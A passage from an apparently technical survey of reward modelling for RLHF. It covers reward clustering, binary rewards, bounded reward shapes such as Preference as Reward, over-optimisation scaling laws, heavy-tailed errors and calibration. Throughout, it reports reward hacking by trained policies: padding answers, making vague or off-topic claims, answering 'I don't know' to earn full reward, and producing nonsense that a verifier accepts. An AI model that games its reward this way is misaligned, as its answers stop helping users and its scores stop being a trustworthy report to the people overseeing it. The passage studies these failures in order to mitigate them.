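| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

One of the results counted as "level" is a drop from 51.6 to 33.4, because the three clustered runs had a standard deviation of 28.3. In one of those runs, the policy answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question. This also happened with raw scores.

On MATH, clustering mostly limited the harm from unreliable reward models. It helped most with ArmoRM, whose raw scores led to very poor policies, but even with clustering those policies scored below the untrained model. With Skywork V1, the best of the four reward models after clustering, the gains were at most 1.6 points.

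All of this evidence comes from one base model and one algorithm. The choice of algorithm matters, because training on raw scores without GRPO's division would also have kept the advantages in groups like Group B small, without extra computation. The team didn't run that comparison.

### Binary rewards as a defence against hacking

The coarsest grouping has only two levels, pass and fail, so a small stylistic improvement doesn't raise the reward unless it turns a fail into a pass. Earlier comparisons of scales with different numbers of levels mostly measured accuracy, but two projects from 2025 examined reward hacking directly.

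Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a chatbot for emotional conversation. One of their reward models, based on the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, estimated the probability that the chatbot's answer was better than a fixed reference answer. They used this estimate either directly, as a continuous reward, or converted to a yes-or-no reward. The yes-or-no reward delayed reward hacking, in which the chatbot wrote ever longer answers. The evidence is training curves for a single reward model, and the paper doesn't report how often the delay would occur across repeated runs.

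Other results from the same project show the limits of a binary reward. One judge gave a binary verdict on whether a sentence sounded human, without seeing the conversation. It was right 91 percent of the time on test data, but the policy still exploited it severely by writing natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context. When the team trained its judge of empathy by reinforcement learning, a pass/fail reward soon saturated and performance on held-out data declined. Making the reward finer, by multiplying it by a graded score for the judge's reasoning, kept the improvement steady.

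*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards for factual accuracy. The binary reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between an answer and a set of retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. The continuous alternative, VeriScore, is the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. The table shows results in percent for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to a reference model's.

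| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Judge's rating of overall quality, 0–10 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Both factual rewards reduced false claims by a similar amount, but training on VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while training on the binary reward lowered it by only 0.8. The policy trained on VeriScore learned to write vague, trivially true statements and to add correct but irrelevant facts. In biographies, the policy trained on the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

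The policy gave fewer wrong short answers after training, in large part because saying "I don't know" contradicts no document and so earns full reward. It gave this response to 55 percent of the questions in one test set. When it had to guess, it was about as accurate as before training.

The two rewards also check different things, so the table can't show how much the binary form contributed. In one further test, converting VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5 didn't remove its sensitivity to style, and the policy's general usefulness still declined. In another, the verifier that had given the binary verdicts rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead, and the policy exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles. A binary reward therefore seems to help when the verdict is sound, but it can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

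A binary reward that requires every claim to be correct also favours short answers. If each claim is correct with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, an answer with five claims is free of errors 59 percent of the time and one with twenty claims only 12 percent, although the expected share of correct claims is 90 percent in both cases. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy exploited this by writing brief, uninformative answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented it.

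### Removing a false preference at its source

Neither clustering nor a binary reward can remove a bonus for style that is larger than the gap between a good answer and a poor one. The theory of thresholds under uniform errors assumes no such bonus exists. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies cases where this assumption fails, in which an edit reverses the order of two answers' scores without changing their content or how people would rank them.

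An alternative is to correct the preference during training. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features, and label either answer as the winner with equal probability. They work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's log-probability, multiplied by a constant, as its implicit reward. If $m$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of two tied answers, the average loss and its slope are

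$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \ell'(m) = \tfrac12\tanh(m/2).$$

The loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where the model is indifferent between the two answers. Training on a tied pair therefore produces a strong correction when the false gap between the implicit rewards is large, and no correction when the rewards are already equal. For this reason, Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest gaps. In tests that included language models, their selection methods reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, while adding fewer pairs.

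They did not test this on reward models for reinforcement learning, but the Bradley-Terry loss has the same form, so tied pairs should also push a reward model toward equal scores. To use the method, a developer must know which irrelevant feature to suspect and be able to change it without changing the quality of the answer. Clustering does not require this knowledge, but it relies on the scores alone to determine which gaps are too small to matter.

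## Bounding rewards to limit over-optimisation

Bounding methods limit the reward an answer can receive, or make each further point of score worth less than the last. They target answers that the reward model overrates and therefore scores far above the rest. Grouping, which removes small gaps between answers of similar quality, does little about these high scores.

### Why very high scores are suspect

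Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of eight answers then scores 2.01 above the mean on average, but its true quality is only 1.01 above the mean, because picking the highest score selects for positive errors as well as for quality. With 100 answers, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77.

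Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If $q$ is the quality, $\bar q$ its mean, and $e$ an error that averages zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \bar q + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,(r-\bar q).$$

The fraction is less than 1, so the expected overestimate grows with the score. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that an acceptance threshold can make it worse. Suppose a change makes a system worse by $e$, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of $e$. If the developer accepts the change only when the measurement shows an improvement, the accepted measurements overstate the change's true effect by $1.53e$ on average.

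In the simple model, however, more optimisation still improves quality, though by less than it raises the score. Quality can fall only if the scores contain a kind of error that is not in this model.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured such declines. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

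The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-N sampling and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. According to the formulas, the gain falls back to zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence with best-of-N sampling and at 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

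Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell more slowly. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In these runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, because it made the policy stop sooner without improving the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

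They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

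Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the attainable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. They reason that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and that the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution grows only like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

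The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied $M$, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. The predicted form, $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, though $\log M$ did nearly as well for the smallest proxy. By this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent, so collecting more data is a slow way to make high scores trustworthy. The experiments used best-of-N sampling and reweighted samples, and did not train a policy.

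Combining several reward models doesn't always prevent reward hacking either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that it persists when the models share the same errors.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is meant to stop a policy from being optimised towards extreme scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

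Suppose the starting policy's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Those answers score $1.5t$ on average, so a policy that gives them with probability $1/t$ raises its average score by about 1.5. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.08 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) with $t = 100$, and 0.002 nats with $t = 10{,}000$. The policy can therefore gain reward with almost no divergence, and true quality stays the same if the high scores are errors. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, giving answers above $t$ with probability $1/t$ requires a divergence of 5 nats with $t = 10$ and 50 nats with $t = 100$.

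Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit.

They then examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. Giving the best one 1 percent of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially.

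Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao's gold scores fell because the reward errors depended on quality, though they can't rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models. One of their examples shows how this dependence does harm even without heavy tails. In it, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the scores are noisy only for mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors, so selecting ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started.

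A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure if the bound applies to each answer's score. Bounding only the average score doesn't help, because a few extreme answers can still bring the average close to its limit with almost no increase in KL divergence. Bounds can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, for which a clipped reward would hide huge gains and losses that are real.

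### Five ways to limit a reward

In the table, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The slope is how much the reward rises when the score rises by one point.

| Method | Reward | Slope | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | $\min(r, 5)$ | 1 below the ceiling, 0 above | Up to 5 |
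| Clipping | $r$, limited to $\mu - s$ and $\mu + s$ | 1 between the limits, 0 outside | Moves with $\mu$ and $s$ |
| Min-max scaling | $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$, with running extremes | $1/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$ | 0 to 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ | $1 - \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ | Below 0 |
| Preference as Reward | $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ | $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})\,\big(1 - \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})\big)$ | 0 to 1 |

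*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the log-sigmoid by defining a good answer as one that people would prefer to the reference. The target policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $P(\text{good})^{1/\beta}$, where $P(\text{good})$ is the chance that the answer is good. Training with a KL penalty multiplies it by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward. The two agree if $u = \log P(\text{good})$, which under the Bradley-Terry model is $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. Subtracting the reference's score also removes the arbitrary offset of each prompt's scores, which would otherwise determine where the curve bends.

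One answer might beat the reference with a probability of 99 percent and another with 99.9 percent. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

The log-sigmoid is also useful for combining rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45 and 99 percent. Their raw scores have the same sum. The transformed scores favour the balanced answer, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and the balanced answer's product is 1.8 times as large. In PPO experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed rewards gave higher win rates than the raw ones at the same KL divergence.

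*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, since revised) drops the logarithm. Its reward, called *Preference as Reward* (PAR), is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer beats a reference answer. The starting policy writes ten reference answers and the reward is the average over them, though using one worked about as well.

PAR and the log-sigmoid flatten almost identically at high scores. At 4 points above the reference, both have a slope of 0.018. At 4 points below it, PAR's slope is again 0.018, but the log-sigmoid's is 0.98. The log-sigmoid therefore keeps pushing the policy away from its worst answers, while PAR is sensitive mainly to score differences near the reference. Wang and colleagues also set their reference higher. For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores.

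### Group A under the sigmoid

The table applies PAR to Group A with a single reference score of 1.40, first using the original scores and then after adding 4 to every score. It also gives the advantages after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Original score | PAR reward at first | PAR reward after +4 | GRPO advantage at first | GRPO advantage after +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 (good) | 0.668 | 0.991 | +1.02 | +0.86 |
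| 2.05 (good) | 0.657 | 0.991 | +0.95 | +0.83 |
| 2.00 (good) | 0.646 | 0.990 | +0.88 | +0.80 |
| 1.95 (good) | 0.634 | 0.990 | +0.81 | +0.77 |
| 1.20 (fair) | 0.450 | 0.978 | −0.32 | +0.05 |
| 1.15 (fair) | 0.438 | 0.977 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| 0.40 (poor) | 0.269 | 0.953 | −1.44 | −1.56 |
| 0.35 (poor) | 0.259 | 0.950 | −1.50 | −1.71 |

The gap between the best and worst rewards shrinks from 0.41 to 0.04. With plain mean-centred advantages, the toy update at first raises the combined probability of the good answers from 50 to 57 percent, but after the rise the same update raises it only from 50 to 50.6 percent. Learning slows once the policy has moved well above the reference, which is the purpose of the method.

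Dividing by the standard deviation largely reverses this, because it cancels any overall shrinkage. The gap between the highest and lowest advantages is 2.53 at first and 2.56 after the rise, and the good answers reach 84 and 79 percent respectively. The sigmoid still changes the relative spacing. The update lowers the combined probability of the two fair answers from 25 to 12 percent at first, but only to 18 percent after the rise. The range among the four good answers' advantages falls from 0.21 to 0.09, so small differences at the top have less influence on the update.

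That remaining protection works only when a group's scores vary widely. If all eight scores in Group B lie about 4 points above the reference, the sigmoid is almost a straight line over their narrow range, so it only lowers the top answer's GRPO advantage from 1.46 to 1.45.

### A comparison on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues compared these methods by training the small model Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each policy's answers with those of the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates in the table are adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench tests two-turn conversations and is scored out of ten.

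| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Clipped at running mean ± one deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

The failed policies produced long and often meaningless text. One answered a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with a string of invented technical phrases.

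These figures describe the policy at the end of one pass over the data, so they measure how well each method withstands long training. A method that peaked early and then collapsed scores poorly. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less. In a second pass over the data, the win rate under min-max scaling declined, while PAR's stayed high.

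The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of bounding from that of a stronger KL penalty. All methods used a coefficient of 0.005, and the trainer subtracted the penalty from the shaped reward. PAR's slope is at most 0.25, so its penalty has at least the relative weight that a coefficient of 0.02 would have with unshaped scores. That weight grows as scores move away from the reference. Min-max scaling is linear, but it also increases the penalty's relative weight, because it divides the scores by their whole range. In a separate test on unshaped rewards, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. A fair test would tune the coefficient for each method.

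There is better evidence that the shape of the curve matters. The team tried a steeper sigmoid, $\sigma(3(r - r_{\text{ref}} - 3))$, which has the same limits as PAR but is almost flat at the reference score and steepest 3 points above it. The policy learned slowly at first, and reward hacking followed later. Bounding the reward between 0 and 1 therefore did not prevent reward hacking when the curve was steepest at high scores.

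### Why clipping may fail

Clipping at bounds set by running statistics limits the reward at any moment. But as training raises the scores, the running mean $\mu$ rises, and so does the highest possible reward.

For Group A, the limits are 0.71 and 2.09 if we use the group's own statistics in place of the running ones. These limits change only the top score and the two lowest, and the resulting rewards span 1.37 points. If all scores rise by 4 and the statistics adjust fully, the limits become 4.71 and 6.09, and the rewards still span 1.37 points. With a fixed ceiling of 5, all the good and fair answers would receive exactly 5 after the same rise. If scores rose by 1 more point, every answer in the group would receive the same reward.

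This is an inference, since Fu and colleagues didn't directly compare moving limits with fixed ones, but it agrees with their finding that a low fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking. Clipping also applies the same limits to every prompt, so if a prompt's scores have a high offset, all its answers may exceed the upper limit and receive the same score.

Fixed limits on rewards don't always matter. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested limits from ±1 to ±10, and no limits, on school mathematics problems. Accuracy varied between 52 and 58 percent without a clear trend, and the run without limits was among the best. The method keeps retraining its reward model as the policy changes, which may correct overestimated rewards before the policy has exploited them for long.

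### Critic stability or normalisation?

Fu and colleagues explain PAR's benefit mainly by its effect on the *critic*, PPO's value network. The critic learns to predict rewards by minimising squared errors. Very large rewards make accurate prediction harder, and poor predictions produce extreme advantages and overly large policy updates. In their runs, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR.

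They support this with a theorem that the variance of the total reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They set $\gamma$ to 0.999, which makes the limit a million, too loose to explain much. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit, because a final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

If the critic is the weak point, PAR should help less with GRPO, which has no critic. The team found roughly this when they compared PAR with unshaped rewards on four base models, using the HH-RLHF conversation dataset. With PPO, unshaped rewards led Gemma2-9B to collapse completely and Llama-3.1-8B to collapse sharply, while both remained stable with PAR. With GRPO, neither reward caused a collapse. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with unshaped rewards and ended near 62 percent with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate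 was slightly higher with unshaped rewards, at 84 percent compared with 81 percent for PAR.

The Group A example suggests a second explanation, that GRPO's group normalisation reverses most of the sigmoid's shrinking of the rewards. The evidence isn't enough to choose between the two. The team's PPO also normalises advantages, but over each batch, so it enlarges the rewards again if most prompts have moved far above the reference. PAR's success with PPO therefore can't come only from smaller updates. But critic stability can't explain why PAR still helped Llama under GRPO. Running PAR with GRPO but without the division would separate the two explanations.

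In another setting, group normalisation clearly undid a bound. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to do household tasks in a text-based simulator and gave them a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next. The bonus could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1, while success added 10. But when every attempt in a group failed, most of the differences in reward came from the bonus, and the division step in normalisation scaled them up to full size. The policy learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Success was 0 or 1 percent both with this bonus and with one a tenth the size. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of training without the bonus.

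### Accuracy among the best answers

Flattening the top of the scale has a cost if the differences there are real. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that these are the differences that matter most. They assume that both true quality and proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the starting policy's answers. The best policy under a KL penalty gives an answer with proxy score $u$ a weight of $e^{u/\beta}$, so its average quality is

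$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du},$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers with that score. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, whatever mistakes the proxy makes. With $\beta = 0.1$, 63 percent of the policy's answers come from the top tenth of proxy scores.

The table uses this formula to compare three proxies: an accurate one, one that reverses the order of the better half of the answers, and one that reverses the order of the worse half. The starting policy's average quality is 0.50.

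| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Accurate proxy | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Errors among the worse answers hardly matter once the policy has moved some way from its starting point, but errors among the better ones reproduce the rise, peak and decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Every proxy score in this example lies between 0 and 1, so over-optimisation can occur without extreme scores or a heavy tail.

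Even a reward with only two values can fail badly. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training raised the share of a policy's answers that an automatic verifier accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong even before training. Bounds limit how much reward an overrated answer can receive, but they can't help when it receives the same reward as a correct one.

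Zhang and colleagues therefore try to score the best answers more accurately. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two strong answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. After four rounds of refinement with varied strong answers, the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences rose from 40 to 48 percent for pairs of high-quality answers. These figures can be below one half because ties counted as wrong. For weaker answers, agreement rose from 66 to 70 percent.

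The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these rubrics with GRPO. On medical prompts, the policy beat a stronger model in 22 percent of comparisons when trained with the original rubrics and 34 percent when trained with the refined ones. In longer runs, the win rate under the original rubrics peaked early and then dropped quickly, even though rubric scores are also bounded, while the decline under the refined rubrics came much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and acted as the judge, but scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, followed the same pattern.

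This argument against bounding applies only where the reward model can rank the highest-scoring answers correctly. Where it can't, flattening their rewards removes mostly errors. Fu and colleagues found that PAR's preference score stopped tracking the judged win rate above about 0.8, which corresponds to 1.4 points above the reference. In Group A, the good answers start below that level, at 0.63 to 0.67, where the sigmoid is still steep. After the 4-point rise, even the poor answers are above it, and the four good answers' rewards differ by only 0.0014.

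A developer could restore the lost slope by taking new reference answers from the improved policy, but the limit would then rise with the policy, as it does when clipping follows the running mean. Raising the reference is safe only if the reward model has also become better at ranking answers at that higher level.

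## Whether score gaps match real differences: calibration and uncertainty

Preference as Reward derives win probabilities from score gaps. At high scores, these probabilities stopped matching the judged win rates, though the higher-scoring answer may still have been the better one.

### What a calibrated gap means

A reward model is *calibrated* if its score gaps correctly predict how often people prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 implies a 62 percent preference, so among all pairs with that gap, the higher-scoring answer should win 62 percent of the time. Multiplying every score by 4 adds no information about the answers, but it widens the gap to 2, which implies an 88 percent preference. The order of the answers and the model's accuracy stay the same, and people still prefer the higher-scoring answer only 62 percent of the time.

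By this standard, Group B's scores are nearly right. Its widest gap, 0.08, implies that the higher-scoring answer would be preferred 52 percent of the time, when the two answers are equally good. Dividing by the group's standard deviation stretches that gap to 2.92, which would imply 95 percent. A calibrated reward model therefore keeps the policy from learning such false differences only if the trainer preserves the relative sizes of gaps across groups, for example by multiplying all groups' scores by the same number.

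Calibration can also distinguish compressed A from Group B, which the standard deviation can't. The widest gap in compressed A is 0.07, which again implies that people would choose the best answer over the worst 52 percent of the time, but they would actually do so far more often. Human comparisons would show that compressed A's gaps are too small and Group B's are not.

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability and averages the mismatch:

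$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{mean stated probability}_b\,\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into bin $b$. In the example above, the ECE is 0 before the multiplication and 0.26 after it.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a reward model useful. If the two answers in each pair appear in random order, a model whose scores always imply a 50 percent chance that the first answer is preferred has an ECE of zero but can't rank anything. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a model implies a 70 percent chance on both mathematics and chat prompts, it looks calibrated when the true rates are 90 percent for mathematics and 50 percent for chat and the two kinds of prompt are equally common.

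### Calibration on RewardBench 2

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It left out the benchmark's ties section, and every other prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. It used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers and gives answer $i$ the probability $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$ of being the best. (The paper's printed formula omits the exponential, which is needed to handle negative scores.) The predictions for all four answers were pooled into ten bins.

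Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. This correlation was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among individual categories, it was strongest for safety and detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more a matter of degree in the first two categories, while a small mistake in the other two can make the whole answer wrong.

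Part of the mismatch may come from the scale of each model's scores, which affects the ECE but not the accuracy. A developer could correct this part with a single multiplier fitted to held-out comparisons. The study doesn't separate this kind of miscalibration from errors that vary between prompts, which one multiplier can't correct. It also doesn't establish whether better-calibrated reward models lead to better policies.

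### Learning gap sizes from graded preferences

Annotators often record how much better an answer is, using labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use these labels. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the gap inside the loss, with values of up to 3 for the strongest preferences, so those pairs needed a larger gap to reach the same loss. The HelpSteer2 team instead multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. In both methods, the developer has to guess what number to assign to "slightly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) uses labels $z$ between 0 and 1 in a cross-entropy loss, for which the best-fitting gap is $\log\frac{z}{1-z}$. A label of 0.75 gives a gap of 1.1.

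Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn these values from the data. Their labels run from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). The model learns thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ and, in the symmetric version, uses the same values with a minus sign for the negative labels. If the score gap is $s$, the probabilities of the labels 0 and 1 are

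$$P(0) = \sigma(\zeta_1 - s) - \sigma(-\zeta_1 - s), \qquad P(1) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - s),$$

and the other labels follow the same pattern. With thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, a gap of 1 gives "slightly better" a probability of 24 percent, "about equal" and "better" 20 percent each, and "significantly better" 18 percent. The remaining 18 percent goes to the three negative labels.

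$P(0)$ is highest at $s = 0$, so pairs labelled "about equal" teach the model to give both answers similar scores. This addresses oversensitivity during training, as Moya and colleagues' tied pairs do for DPO, without requiring a guess about which irrelevant feature causes the problem.

The team trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. The symmetric version had the best overall score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The symmetric version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for plain Bradley-Terry training. The average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50.

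Afsharrad and colleagues take the smaller gaps as a sign that the remaining errors are less confident, though part of the 87 percent reduction may be a change of scale, because the two models need not share a unit. If the model ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up its scores and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss, so the team added a penalty on large thresholds, which also holds the scores down. A change of scale would not affect the number of errors, which also fell.

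A further test compared learning the thresholds jointly with the reward model against fitting them after ordinary training. On 448 held-out pairs, the jointly trained model predicted the exact label 30 percent of the time and came within one level 73 percent of the time. The best figures for thresholds fitted afterwards were 16 and 49 percent. Two of the three models with later thresholds did worse on exact labels than the 14 percent expected from random guessing among seven labels. This suggests that the thresholds fit poorly, possibly because eight epochs of training had inflated the score gaps on pairs the models had already seen. The team did not train a policy with any of these reward models.

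### Comparing one preference with another

People may use a rating scale inconsistently even when they agree on which answer is better. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, therefore ask a simpler question about two pairs of answers: which preference is stronger? If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then A's lead should exceed C's. The loss uses the weaker pair's gap as a margin for the stronger pair:

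$$-\log \sigma\big(g_{\text{strong}} - \mathrm{sg}[g_{\text{weak}}]\big).$$

Here $g$ is a pair's score gap, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) makes the optimiser treat the margin as a constant. Without the stop-gradient, the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Suppose the stronger pair has a gap of 0.7 and the weaker one 0.5. The ordinary loss pushes the stronger gap up with a slope of 0.33, and the margin raises that slope to 0.45.

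These labels rank the gaps by size but don't determine their scale. Multiplying all scores by 4 doesn't change which gaps are larger, but it does change the probabilities the scores imply. The method can therefore improve the relative sizes of the gaps without making those probabilities correct.

The team tested the idea in DPO, where the policy supplies its own implicit rewards. They limited the margin to a fixed range and computed it with a slowly updated copy of the policy to keep training stable. In the first experiment, they derived the labels from UltraFeedback's numerical scores. *Random* sampling compares random pairs of preferences, so strong preferences are more often the stronger of the two. *Iterative* sampling gives every preference the same number of weaker partners. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B. The team used a larger reward model, UltraRM, to measure win rates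 against plain DPO.

| Training | Correlation of gaps with UltraFeedback's | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.29 | 71.2% | – |
| Margins taken directly from the scores | 0.34 | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss weighted by the score gaps | 0.34 | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Preferences over preferences, random | 0.36 | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Preferences over preferences, iterative | 0.24 | 80.0% | 57.8% |

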